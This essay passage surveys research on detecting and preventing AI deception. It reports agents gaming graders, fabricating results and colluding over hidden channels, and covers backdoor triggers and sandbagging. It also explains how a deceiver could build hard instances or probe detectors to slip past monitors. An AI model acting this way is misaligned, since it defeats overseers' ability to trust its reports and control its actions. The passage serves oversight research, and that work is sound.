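A proof about a related task shows how contrived a hard instance can be. *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2026) considers an AI system that has to check whether it can interpret its own rules consistently. The task sounds practical because some developers train models to follow a written list of principles.

An instance consists of ambiguous terms with two meanings each, constraints on which meanings can go together, and a statement that at least one reading satisfies every constraint. The problem is to decide whether the statement is true. Young translates a 3-SAT formula into an instance by turning each variable into a term, the variable's two truth values into the term's two meanings, and each clause into a constraint. A consistent reading exists exactly when some assignment makes the formula true, so the problem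 is NP-complete.

Young illustrates the problem with three principles. "Be helpful" can mean giving users what they ask for or serving their best interests. "Be honest" can mean not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions. "Protect privacy" can mean not sharing data or not recording conversations. There are two constraints:

- If being helpful means giving users what they ask for, protecting privacy cannot mean not recording, because good answers need the conversation history.
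- If being honest means correcting misconceptions, being helpful must mean serving users' best interests.

Five of the eight readings satisfy both constraints. This example lacks the general problem's difficulty because each constraint involves only two terms. A rulebook made of such constraints is a 2-SAT formula, which a program can check in polynomial time however many terms it has.

A hard rulebook needs many constraints that each involve three terms. The eight-clause formula from the first section would become a rulebook with three ambiguous terms and eight constraints, each forbidding one of the eight possible readings. Nobody would write such a rulebook on purpose, and it is far too small to be hard for a computer. Random formulas are hardest at about 4.26 clauses per variable. At that ratio, a rulebook with 300 ambiguous terms would have about 1,280 three-term constraints.

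NP-hardness sets no minimum time for an individual instance, so a system that quickly answers a complex question about its rules may still have checked them completely, though Young suggests otherwise. For example, a computer can check all eight readings of the three principles almost instantly.

Young defends the simplified model by arguing, correctly, that richer language would not make the worst case easier. For example, a term with eight meanings is equivalent to three two-way choices. But the rulebooks people write could still all be easy cases.

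A better defence is that a contrived proof can identify a real source of difficulty. In Young's reduction, each constraint is trivial to check by itself, but a meaning that satisfies one constraint can violate another. Young therefore recommends rules that overlap as little as possible, arranged so that settling one meaning forces the next. Similarly, the proof about weighted veto elections relies on an exact split, which is also what made Walsh's hung elections hard in practice.

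The proof also suggests that an overseer would do better to ask whether all consistent readings agree on the terms that matter for safety. In the example they disagree on all three terms, so knowing that a consistent reading exists doesn't reveal which one the system will follow. Young conjectures that checking whether they all agree is even harder, because it combines an NP problem with a coNP problem.

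### What recorded deception depends on

If the hardness comes from interacting conditions, the next step is to look for those conditions in real agents. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) studied reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting how a task is graded instead of doing the task, in 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The models worked on multi-step tasks with a command line, Python and files, and each task offered shortcuts.

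In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain identifiers, which takes about eight tool calls. It instead found the grader's answer file and copied the answers, using two calls. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small model. It read the program that checked submissions, noticed that it never loaded the trained model, and then submitted invented results and an empty model file.

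Copying the answers may not count as deception, but submitting invented results as real ones is at least close to it. In both cases, the shortcut depended on one or two facts that the agent could discover by looking around, and took less work than the honest solution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts on the standard tasks, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero took them in 13.9% of runs. When Thaman made the honest work harder but left the shortcuts unchanged, the rate rose for all 13 models, reaching 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

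Deception in games has been similarly simple. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version of *Among Us*, in which a few impostors try to eliminate the crewmates, who can vote out anyone they suspect. Copies of Llama 3.2, an open-weight model from 2024, played every role. Each game had four to eight players, and the games were split evenly among 11 combinations of crewmate and impostor numbers.

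The impostors mostly made vague or hedged remarks and rarely said anything outright false. They deceived more under social pressure, but this had no reliable effect on who won. An impostor's reason to deceive is a single fact in its private instructions. With five crewmates and three impostors, an observer could easily consider all 56 possible sets of impostors, but identifying the right one is difficult because innocent players make vague remarks too.

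In *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026), models decide for themselves whether to deceive. Five players secretly choose to cooperate or defect, then play cards that help or harm a shared mission. The game shuffles the cards before revealing them, so nobody can see who played a harmful one. Even five cooperators who play perfectly have about a 9% chance of playing three harmful cards through bad luck. At the end of a mission, the cooperators can accuse one player of defecting.

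Olson and colleagues ran more than 1,000 games with 12 models and ten settings, including a hospital and an insurance company. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose to cooperate 95% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 20% of the time. Olson and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the successful deceptive remarks by type. Outright falsehoods made up at most 9% of these remarks for any model, and most models relied mainly on influencing the other players.

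Correct accusations earned more points when defectors were harder to find. If one of the other four players was a defector, a correct accusation scored 4, a false one −1.25, and accusing nobody 0.5. A random guess would average about 0.06. The models averaged roughly 1.1 to 1.7, well above guessing but far from perfect. If there had always been one defector and the models had always accused someone, an average of 1.7 would mean they were right about 56% of the time. The other four players could have only 16 combinations of roles, so more computing time would not have helped much.

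### One run or every input

These studies are about what happened in a particular run, whereas the hardness theorems concern what an agent would do on any possible input. Thaman's detector applies fixed rules to the complete log of a run, checking for example whether the agent read a forbidden file. The computation required grows with the length of the log, not with the number of inputs the agent might have received.

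Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and agreed with the detector on 47. Thaman also checked 50 unflagged runs and found no missed exploits, but a sample that small only shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 6% of unflagged runs contain an exploit. Since the average exploit rate Thaman measured was 6.5%, the true rate could be almost twice as high.

An audit can also compare a run with what the agents could have done instead. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this for cooperative tasks such as scheduling meetings and assigning software tickets. A scoring rule specifies what the agents should jointly achieve. After a run, the audit calculates each agent's regret, the number of points it could have gained by changing only its own choice. Suppose two colluding agents could each have gained 1 point, and two others could have gained 3 and 5. The average regret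 is 1 for the colluders and 4 for the others, so the colluders have an advantage of 3.

With six agents and ten options each, calculating every agent's regret takes about 60 evaluations. To measure the damage to the whole group, the audit also needs the best possible joint outcome. Finding it is NP-hard in general, and here there are a million combinations. Nakamura and colleagues use brute force when they do not already know the best outcome. An ordinary audit may therefore include an NP-hard problem that the overseer can still solve because the instance is small. However, the audit assumes that the overseer knows which agents might be colluding.

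All this evidence is biased towards easy cases, because researchers can only record deception that they notice. An agent that deceives on one input in 2^100 would look honest in every log anyone is likely to collect, so the studies cannot show that such agents are rare. They show only that the deception people have found so far doesn't need a complicated condition.

### Traces in words, actions and activations

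A formula-guarded agent reveals only its one choice, but language-model agents often write down their reasons. Among the models in Thaman's study that expose their reasoning, 72% of exploit runs included an explicit rationale. DeepSeek-R1-Zero described its invented results as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed the other 28%, but those exploits were visible in the tool logs.

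An overseer can also remove opportunities for exploits. Thaman hid the grader's files, protected the scoring code and checked intermediate steps, which reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The share of tasks the agents solved barely changed, falling from 83.2% to 82.8%.

Agents' messages don't always match their actions. Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models by giving pairs of agents a secret channel without asking them to collude. In 11 models, the pair's advantage over the other agents was larger than in runs without the channel. But a language-model judge rated the conversation at least one point more collusive, on a scale from 0 to 5, for only two models. When the researchers told the pair to put its own interests first, both measures showed an effect in 15 models. In cases of "collusion on paper", agents planned to collude but then chose harmless actions.

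When nobody asked the agents to collude, the rise in advantage for 11 of 19 models could easily be noise. If the channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more models would show a rise about a third of the time. The chance of 15 or more would be about 1%, so that result is much harder to explain as noise.

Activations provide another kind of evidence. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* introduces NARCBench, a benchmark in which language-model agents collude in committees, in tasks such as code review, and in blackjack. In the blackjack games, they hide signals about the cards in their public behaviour. The detectors use probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. AUROC, a standard measure of such detectors, is the chance that a randomly chosen colluding run gets a higher score than a randomly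 chosen honest one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

Among probes trained on committees, the best method for each of four open-weight models scored 0.99 to 1.00 on the blackjack games. A version of Claude Sonnet that read only the transcripts caught 11 of 20 colluding runs, even when given examples of collusion. The probes worked only partly in environments where agents began to collude without being told to. In one such environment, the agents put their coordination into words in just 2 of 229 colluding episodes.

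Mohsin and Rahman tested what such probes detect by adding agents that received the instruction to collude but refused. A probe trained by the NARCBench method did not distinguish these agents from colluders (AUROC 0.46). The best new probe separated them perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction and private messages from the text it processed.

The activations also contained some evidence of a real decision. When every agent got the same prompt and could choose whether to collude, a probe trained on those choices still scored 0.73 at distinguishing colluders from refusers without the instruction. In another test, fine-tuning gave some agents a collusive goal without any instruction, and a probe identified them with an AUROC of 0.995. Detecting an agent's decision is therefore harder than detecting its instructions, but it may be possible.

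The scan statistics in their monitor can skip most coalitions because the most suspicious coalition of any given size consists of the highest-scoring agents. The monitor can therefore sort the agents by score and compare one candidate coalition per size, which leaves 39 candidates in a group of 40. If suspicion depended on how particular agents' messages related to each other, sorting would not be enough and the search could become hard again.

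Some collusion takes place in channels that nobody monitors. The NARCBench paper describes a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which agents exploited a flaw in a package manager to set up unmonitored channels and coordinate attacks on a third party. A faster algorithm for analysing the official channels would not have revealed those messages.

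### Examples without reliable labels

Testing a deception detector requires examples known to be deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label either way. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something.

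Strategic deception can look the same as instinct or habit. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, while a poker player bluffs based on a belief about how the opponent will react. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play could be acting out of habit or trying to change its owner's mind. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, that suggests a learned habit.

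Smith and colleagues see the same ambiguity in a model that processed loan applications. One copy summarised each application, and another used the summary to make a decision. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which the monitor didn't penalise. The summaries alone don't show whether the model planned to hide the reason for its decisions or just acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries about some applicants.

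A model prompted to play a dishonest character may only be following instructions in a story. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its answers elsewhere may be sincere.

Wrong labels can make a bad detector look better than a good one. If 200 of 1,000 examples labelled "deceptive" are really role-play, a perfect detector of strategic deception would flag only 800 and appear to miss a fifth of the cases, while one that only recognised the prompts could flag all 1,000. Mohsin and Rahman exposed a similar mistake by including agents that were given the instruction but refused to follow it.

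Smith and colleagues recommend changing a model's situation in controlled ways to see whether its behaviour depends on what others will believe. They also discuss using the model's written reasoning to decide on labels, a method they considered sound for 2025 models but perhaps not for later ones. Actions are easier to label because this doesn't require deciding what an agent believed or intended. Thaman, for example, could tell from a log that an agent had opened a forbidden file.

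### Training records that cannot reveal a hack

Sometimes the missing information is about the task itself. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method in which an automatic verifier accepts or rejects a model's responses. The verifier may, for example, run the model's code on a set of tests. The model gets a reward of 1 for each accepted response and 0 for each rejected one. Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier accepts every correct response but may also accept some incorrect ones, which they call hacks.

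Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of responses at the start of training and 80% at the end. If every accepted response is correct, the model has improved. But if hacks make up 10% of accepted responses at the start and 40% at the end, the share of all responses that are correct has fallen from 54% to 48%, even though the rewards are the same as in the first case.

Moya and colleagues prove that the whole training record can also be the same. They compare a world in which every accepted response is correct with one in which some are hacks, keeping the prompts, verifier, starting model and training algorithm fixed. Training responds only to the verifier, so the record has the same probability distribution in both worlds, even if it includes every response, reward, gradient and model weight. Any monitor that uses only this record must therefore raise alarms equally often in both, however much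 computing time it has.

The theorem assumes that the monitor has no information about correctness beyond the verifier's judgements. A programmer reading the responses may know from outside the record what the code should do, and so may spot a response that merely memorises the test answers. The theorem therefore does not prove that people or capable models cannot recognise hacks.

Additional checks can supply the missing information. If 5% of accepted responses are hacks, auditing 59 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Moya and colleagues also used audits to correct the training of a language model whose rewards were rising while its correctness fell, which reversed the decline. Thaman's benchmark used hidden data for a similar purpose. The empty model file passed the visible checks, but a separate grader detected the problem by recalculating the results.

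### Comparing matched tasks

A single failure may also provide too little information to tell whether an agent was trying. Smith and colleagues count deliberate underperformance among the risks of strategic deception. For example, an agent might do badly on an evaluation because it reasons that a poor result makes its deployment more likely.

An overseer could test whether a model is holding back by giving it matched tasks that differ only in their stated purpose. Suppose the model completes 10% of graded items when the tasks are described as safety research and 16% when they are described as research to make AI more capable. The gap could mean that the model is holding back on safety research, even if no single run looks suspicious.

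The comparison works because it changes a task's purpose while keeping its difficulty about the same. An overseer would need about 490 independent items for each framing to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 16% at the usual 5% significance level.

Even then, the overseer would not know which failures were deliberate. With 1,000 items in each group, the model would fail 900 in the safety group and 840 in the other, an excess of 60, or one in 15 of the failures in the safety group. Individual deliberate failures might look the same as honest mistakes, and a more powerful program for analysing a single transcript might not be able to separate them.

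### The agent and its environment

Some researchers go further and argue that deception is a property of an agent together with its environment. Whether an action deceives someone depends on what that person already knows, what else they can observe and how they interpret the action. In the signalling game, a weak S that defends deceives T because T cannot see S's strength. If a reliable scout told T that S was weak, the same action would not deceive T.

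Detecting deception could be much harder than analysing the agent's program, because it may also depend on facts about the world outside the program. If an AI system explains why a recipe for a protein is safe, an overseer checking whether the explanation is misleading may need to predict what the protein will do and how readers will use the recipe. Even a complete description of the model's weights would not contain all of this information. A system could also mislead people through complicated interactions with its surroundings, even if none of its components looks deceptive.

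But an overseer often wants to know whether an agent is trying to deceive, not whether it will succeed. It may be possible to study this in a simple environment where the facts are known. An agent that deceives to achieve a goal in a simple test may also do so in more complicated settings. Some properties depend only on the agent, such as whether its weights contain a mechanism for planning lies. A detector for such a mechanism would not need a model of the whole world, though it could miss deception that arises in some other way.

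### How far the fit goes

The closest real counterpart to a formula-guarded agent may be a model with a hidden trigger. Smith and colleagues discuss models that Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024 to misbehave only when a particular phrase appeared. A five-token trigger from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could be any of 10^25 phrases, so a tester who can only run the model has almost no chance of guessing it.

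The trigger is still a simple condition, though, because it is one fixed phrase and not a set of interacting clauses. The NARCBench paper reports that Anthropic researchers found simple probes on activations reliably detected these models. It is also unclear whether the models are deceiving strategically or just producing a trained response.

| Feature | Formula-guarded agent | Model with a hidden trigger | Agents in the studies above |
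|---|---|---|---|
| Condition for deceiving | Logical formula in the program | One phrase learned in training | Usually a role, an instruction or an easy shortcut |
| Independent choices | Any number of hidden bits | A few tokens, with a huge number of combinations | Few in the games and shortcuts |
| Detector's question | Does it deceive on any input? | Does any phrase trigger it? | What happened in this run? |
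| Other traces | None | Activations | Often reasoning, tool logs, actions or activations |

Trained models can have hidden triggers that make them behave badly on extremely rare inputs, so the theorems address a real problem for an overseer who has to certify a model for every input. None of the trigger conditions found in these studies has the complex interactions between clauses that make 3-SAT hard, although researchers would probably struggle to find such a condition if it existed. The theorems are a poor fit for an overseer judging individual runs, because the main obstacles there are uncertain labels, missing observations and limited knowledge of the task, which even a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would not remove.

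## Whether a capable deceiver makes the worst case typical

Most deception recorded in studies of AI agents has been simple, but those agents had little to gain by making it complicated. An agent that expects someone to analyse its behaviour can choose how to deceive. If it always picks the kind of deception the overseer's method handles worst, it no longer matters how rare hard instances are in general.

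### The argument from selection

Yao argues that average performance is what counts for the sorting method Quicksort, but not for AI oversight. Quicksort takes about 25 million comparisons on average to sort a million items and about 500 billion in the worst case, yet programmers readily use it. A capable AI system, however, is an optimiser, and if its goals conflict with human values, it will search for the inputs and loopholes that make oversight fail. A more capable system is then better at finding such failures and could do more harm through them. Yao adds that a single failure may be catastrophic, and that a system can change its surroundings and so create situations that no test covered.

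An agent can make a rare oversight failure likely by searching for plans that cause it. Suppose one plan in a million would get past the overseer. An agent that picks a plan at random has a one-in-a-million chance of success, but one that can recognise such plans and looks through 3 million random plans has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The overseer's error rate over all plans is the same in both cases. If only one plan in 2^100 would work, random search is hopeless, and the agent needs a way to construct one.

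Some researchers argue that verification is hard because the verifier has to handle every possible case. It is easy to write a program that halts, since any program without loops will do, but no method can decide for every program whether it halts. Similarly, a defender has to check a whole piece of software for a flaw that an attacker needs to hide in only one place. Others reply that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once a reviewer, who may be another AI system, points it out. This helps remove flaws, but a reviewer who stops finding them has not shown that none remain.

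People also assume the worst for reasons that have nothing to do with an opponent. Buck Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* separates several that are easy to confuse:

- **Something is optimising against you.** If ten clever people check an unaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden traps, the AI will probably find one that they miss.
- **Most of the possibilities are bad.** A process that isn't trying to cause harm will still usually land on a harmful option if there are few others.
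- **You want a general solution.** Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, because a method that survives this also works in easier conditions.
- **Your effort matters most in worse worlds.** On a common model of how progress reduces risk, a little progress lowers a 50% chance of disaster about 25 times as much as a 1% chance.
- **Unlikely problems add up.** A hundred independent problems with a 1% chance each have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

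A comment on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* adds that the worst case is often much simpler to reason about than realistic cases. That gives theorists a good reason to study the worst case, though its simplicity doesn't make it more likely to occur.

Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, is not an opponent. Shlegeris points out that the danger from training depends on how common dangerous models are among those it might produce, not on whether any exist. If half of those models were aligned, training would produce an aligned one half the time. A misaligned agent, by contrast, can look for any gap its overseers have left, so closing most of the gaps may achieve little.

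The selection argument works only if the deceiver can find instances that defeat the detector and can reach its goal by using them. Finding them may require knowing how the detector works.

### Finding hard instances with known answers

A deceiver that hides behind a hard formula must be able to find an assignment that makes the formula true, or it will never know when to deceive. NP-hardness guarantees that hard instances exist, but it doesn't give the deceiver a way to find them or their answers.

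Someone who knows the detector can get surprisingly far, however. A detector that decides whether formula-guarded agents ever deceive is in effect deciding satisfiability. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007), in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case, Then It Is Easy*, show how to turn any fast but imperfect detector of this kind against itself:

1. Write a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some satisfiable formula of length n defeats a search guided by the detector. The search sets one variable at a time and asks the detector whether the rest can still be satisfied.
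2. Choose a length at which such a failure exists, and run the search on the new formula. If the detector says at once that the formula is unsatisfiable, it is wrong.
3. The detector may instead say that a formula is satisfiable, but then reject it both with the next variable true and with it false. At least one of those three answers is wrong.
4. If the search succeeds, the solution it finds spells out a satisfiable formula that defeats the search. Running the search on that formula must expose an error in one of the same two ways.

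The procedure outputs at most three formulas, and the detector is wrong about at least one. This idea underlies the earlier result that, unless NP problems are easy in the worst case, every fast detector often errs on some samplable distribution. For randomised detectors, under a similar assumption, Vereshchagin's *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper* raises the error rate that a suitable distribution can force from about one sixth to about one third.

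These formulas don't come with satisfying assignments. Assuming only that P ≠ NP, a procedure in *Hard instances for satisfiability and quasi-one-way functions* (Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan, 2009) produces both a satisfiable formula that a given solver wrongly rejects and an assignment that satisfies it. A deceiver could build an agent around this formula. An overseer using that solver would clear the agent, and the deceiver would know which input makes the agent deceive.

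This is the best theoretical support for the selection argument, but it has practical limits. The procedure is guaranteed to work at infinitely many lengths, but the length the deceiver wants may not be one of them. The formulas it gives the solver also describe complete runs of that solver. An hour-long run on one fast processor core takes about 10^13 steps, so such a formula would have trillions of clauses.

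Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a generator that defeats every solver with a given time limit, but the generator needs more time than the solvers do. If it needs the square of their step limit, defeating all one-hour solvers would take 10^26 steps, or more than a billion years on the same core. An overseer with as much computing power as the deceiver could run a solver for longer.

The cryptographic locks described earlier avoid this weakness because they are easy to make and their makers know the keys. The locks require one-way functions, which most cryptographers believe exist. An agent that writes software could make a lock with a standard encryption library, so producing hard instances doesn't require superhuman skill.

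Gradient descent, however, is not known to produce such locks on its own. It improves a network in small steps, but a guess that gets 99 bits of a 100-bit key right opens the lock no better than a random guess. Training will almost certainly never try the right key unless someone puts it in the data. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that training itself may nevertheless drive models towards misalignment that no efficient detector can find.

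### Knowing the detector

An overseer can make a detector harder to target by keeping parts of it secret or choosing them at random. Quicksort, for example, sorts a list by repeatedly picking one item and splitting the others into smaller and larger ones. If it always picks the first item, an enemy can slow it down by supplying a list that is already sorted. If it picks at random, it averages about 25 million comparisons on any list of a million different items, even one an enemy chose.

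Random checks can similarly catch a deceiver who can fool most detectors. Suppose an overseer has ten detectors and secretly picks one for each action, independently and at random, and each of the deceiver's actions fools nine of the ten. A single harmful action gets through 90% of the time, but a plan that needs 20 such actions gets through only about 12% of the time.

A detector is hard to keep secret, though. An agent may read about it, or submit harmless variations and see which ones raise an alarm. Training can also adapt a model to a detector that nobody has described to it. The loan-processing model in the previous section stopped mentioning nationality because a monitor penalised it, whether or not the model knew the monitor existed. Secrecy also does not help against a cryptographic lock, because every fast detector has the same difficulty with it.

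### Reaching a goal through a hard instance

A lock that hides when an agent will do harm may still leave the harm visible. If an agent steals money when it receives a secret phrase, the transfer still appears in the bank's records. The deceiver has to find a plan that is hard to analyse, achieves its goal, and gets past easy checks at every step, such as a review of those records.

A plan that is hard to analyse may also look suspicious. For example, a program for sorting invoices rarely needs an encrypted section that runs only under an unknown condition. How much suspicion is justified depends on how often honest plans are hard to analyse. Suppose 1% of plans are deceptive, and 90% of those are hard to analyse. If only 2% of honest plans are hard to analyse, then about 31% of the hard-to-analyse plans are deceptive. If 30% of honest plans are hard to analyse, that share falls to about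 3%.

A clever deceiver would prefer a plan that looks simple and harmless. Programmers can use a subtle trick to write code that seems to do one thing but does another, and a reviewer who misses the trick will confidently approve the code. This is a serious danger with fallible detectors, including people. It is less of a problem with an errorless detector, because a hard instance only leaves the overseer uncertain, and the overseer can decide in advance how to handle uncertainty.

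Some of these replies become weaker as agents improve:

| Reply to the selection argument | Effect of more capable agents |
|---|---|
| Recorded deception has been simple | Weakens, because better agents can plan and hide more |
| The deceiver doesn't know the detector | Weakens, because better agents can infer more from a few responses |
| Gradient descent does not invent cryptographic locks | Still applies to weights, but not to the code that agents write |
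| Plans that are hard to analyse look suspicious | Weakens if honest work also becomes harder to follow |
| An overseer can refuse whatever lacks a valid proof | Still applies, but may cost more honest work |

### Keeping instances easy

An overseer who can set the rules can reject the instance a deceiver chooses. Yao lists three ways forward: accept risks that nobody can rule out, find kinds of AI that are safe by construction, or limit a system's capability to what people can verify. But an overseer can often restrict what an agent may do without making the agent itself less capable.

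Many websites already do this with their users. It is hard to check that arbitrary HTML, the language of web pages, is harmless, so these sites let users write in a simpler language with commands for headings, links and little else.

An overseer could likewise require an AI agent to build its plans from approved operations. Twenty operations allow about 10 trillion ten-step plans. If the overseer can prove that each operation preserves some safety condition whatever came before it, 20 proofs cover all of those plans. If the only danger comes from one operation directly following another, the overseer has 400 pairs to check. The proofs get harder if an operation can affect later steps in complicated ways, and the agent can't do anything that requires an operation outside the approved set.

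When restriction has too many drawbacks, the overseer can require each plan to come with a certificate, a proof that the plan satisfies a stated condition. The proof may be hard for the agent to find, because the condition covers every possible input, but the overseer only has to check it. A more capable agent can find more proofs, but it cannot make a sound checker accept a proof of something false.

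The certificate can also be a conversation. In an interactive proof, the checker asks random questions that a prover can almost never answer consistently if the claim is false. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) applies this to language-model agents. In one of its test problems, the claim is that each of the about 2.1 million possible inputs to a scrambled circuit has a matching output.

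The protocol for this problem has 990 rounds. In each round, the prover sends a polynomial of degree at most six, and the checker tests it at a random point. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at no more than six points, so a false one is likely to fail. If the checker chose each point from about 2^61 possibilities, a false claim would survive all 990 rounds with probability at most about 3 × 10^(−15), however clever the prover is.

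Such a proof is only as useful as the claim it supports. An overseer can formally state that a program never writes to a certain file, but nobody has a comparable formal statement of "this agent will not deceive anyone".

### The price of refusing uncertain cases

Certificates are effective when the overseer refuses any plan without one. Suppose agents submit 10,000 plans a week, of which 20 are deceptive. The overseer has a tool that makes no errors and can prove 97% of the honest plans safe. The deceivers choose plans that are difficult to check, so the tool exposes only two of the 20.

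If the overseer approves every plan the tool has not exposed as deceptive, 18 deceptive plans go ahead. If the overseer approves only plans the tool has proved safe, no deceptive plans go ahead, but about 300 honest plans are lost, which at $200 each is $60,000 of work a week. Refusing the unproved plans is worth the cost if a deceptive plan does more than about $3,300 of damage on average.

The cost depends heavily on how easily the tool can prove honest plans safe. If agents can rewrite two thirds of the refused honest plans in a form that it can prove safe, the loss falls to about $20,000, and refusal is worthwhile once the average damage per deceptive plan exceeds $1,100. But if the work is so complicated that the tool can prove only 60% of honest plans safe, the overseer loses nearly 4,000 plans a week, worth about $800,000, and the break-even point is about $44,000 per deceptive plan.

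Under this rule, a deceiver gains nothing by choosing a harder instance, because the overseer refuses it. Deceivers therefore can no longer make the worst case typical just by choosing it. The rule's practicality depends on how often honest plans are hard to prove safe, and honest agents have every reason to make their plans easy to prove safe. Deceivers can still exploit a badly worded safety condition or act where nobody is checking. People may also stop following the rule if it blocks too much useful work.

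### Separating duties and targeting checks

An overseer worried about collusion can likewise try to prevent it without detecting it. For example, one agent could propose payments and another approve them, with no way for the two to communicate. If each independently has a 5% chance of being willing to cooperate in a theft, the chance that both are willing is only 0.25%. But two copies of the same model may well make the same choice, so that chance could be close to 5% even if they can't communicate.

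*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* discusses a similar problem inside neural networks. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, looks for mathematical ways to predict how often a network will fail. No single neuron can be deceptive, but deception could arise from how neurons interact, so checking them one at a time would not rule it out. The parts have to be unable to "conspire" as well as individually harmless. The same applies to a group of agents, but an institution has a big advantage over someone analysing a finished network, because it can decide who communicates with whom.

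Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, supports concentrating checks where failure would be most harmful. Nayebi models people and AI agents who exchange messages until they roughly agree on how to value the possible outcomes of their tasks. Some protocols for this exchange rely on sampling. For these, Nayebi proves that when two participants' beliefs differ only slightly, on a rare possibility, the number of samples needed can be inversely proportional to the difference. If the difference is e^(−50), they need about 5 × 10^21 samples before sending their first message.

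Nayebi concludes that sampling will inevitably miss rare, harmful situations in large tasks, and that oversight should focus on the parts that matter most for safety. The proof constructs a particular pair of beliefs, so it is a worst-case result and does not show that every large task is this difficult. The advice still makes sense. Suppose an agent takes a million actions a day, 1,000 of which can move money or change permissions, and the overseer can check 10,000 actions a day. Spreading the checks evenly gives each dangerous action a 1% chance of inspection. The overseer could instead inspect all 1,000 dangerous actions and still check 0.9% of the rest.

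A deceiver will then try to do harm through actions the overseer has classified as safe, which have only a 0.9% chance of inspection. The classification should therefore depend on what an action can do, not on how suspicious it looks. More capable agents may find dangerous uses for actions that seemed safe, so the overseer has to keep revising the classification.

### A conjecture about checkable explanations

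Requiring certificates would be more attractive if safe systems could always supply them. A guarantee covering every case would imply that NP equals coNP, but a weaker one might be enough. Paul Christiano, then at ARC, proposed what became known as the no-coincidence conjecture. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were threes, mathematicians would expect an explanation.

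Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states a precise version for reversible circuits, which turn strings of 3n bits into strings of the same length, with no two inputs giving the same output. The "coincidence" is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. In a random circuit, each has about a one in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so one would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none is around 10^(−445).

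Some circuits do have this property for a simple reason. If a circuit flips every bit, an input ending in zeros always gives an output ending in ones. The conjecture is that there is a fast verifier for which two things are true:

- For every circuit with the property, some short explanation makes the verifier accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no explanation makes it accept.

If the second condition held for every circuit without the property, the explanations would be proofs. The conjecture is weaker because it allows the verifier to wrongly accept some of these circuits.

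Christiano's question can also be put in terms of neural networks. Suppose a network has 2n input bits and n output numbers, and disaster follows if all the outputs are negative. A network with random weights should have many disastrous inputs, provided its outputs are nearly independent. This holds for wide random networks with some types of unit, such as tanh, but not with ordinary ReLUs. If a network has no disastrous inputs, the hope is that its weights contain a reason that someone could write down and a computer could check. Sceptics suspect that some networks lack disastrous inputs for reasons too complicated to summarise.

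Even if the conjecture is true, it offers less protection against a deceiver than a proof would. A circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest without any visible pattern has about a 37% chance of having the property, so most such circuits have a bad input. The Alignment Research Center still expects the verifier to accept the unchanged bits as a sufficient explanation. Such circuits are rare among random ones, but a deceiver could choose one.

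The conjecture also doesn't provide a way to find the explanations. Cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing beyond what running it would show. If a network's weights could be scrambled this way, analysing them after training would be hopeless in the worst case. The Alignment Research Center therefore hopes to watch training and record each piece of structure as it appears. The record would serve as advice for a method that estimates how often the finished model will cause a catastrophe, even if no test has ever produced one. This requires access to the whole training process, and the centre does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example.

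### Making deception unprofitable

The security agency in the poaching example did better by removing the poacher's incentive to pretend than by trying to recognise pretence. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, apply a similar idea to language-model agents. An agent gets a reward based on only part of what it did, such as its final answer. A second model, the monitor, reads the full record and either describes a deception or reports that there is none. A fixed verifier then scores the monitor's report:

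- **+c** for correctly exposing deception
- **0** for correctly reporting that there was none
- **−c** for a false accusation, a flawed report or a missed deception

The agent's payoff is its reward minus a penalty proportional to this score. Suppose an honest answer earns 10 points and is worth 10, while a deceptive one earns 14 but is worth 6. If the monitor always catches the deception, any penalty above 4 points makes honesty more profitable. Li and colleagues prove that their game has only honest equilibria under a stricter condition, which here requires a penalty above 8 points, the difference between what the deceptive answer earns and what it is worth.

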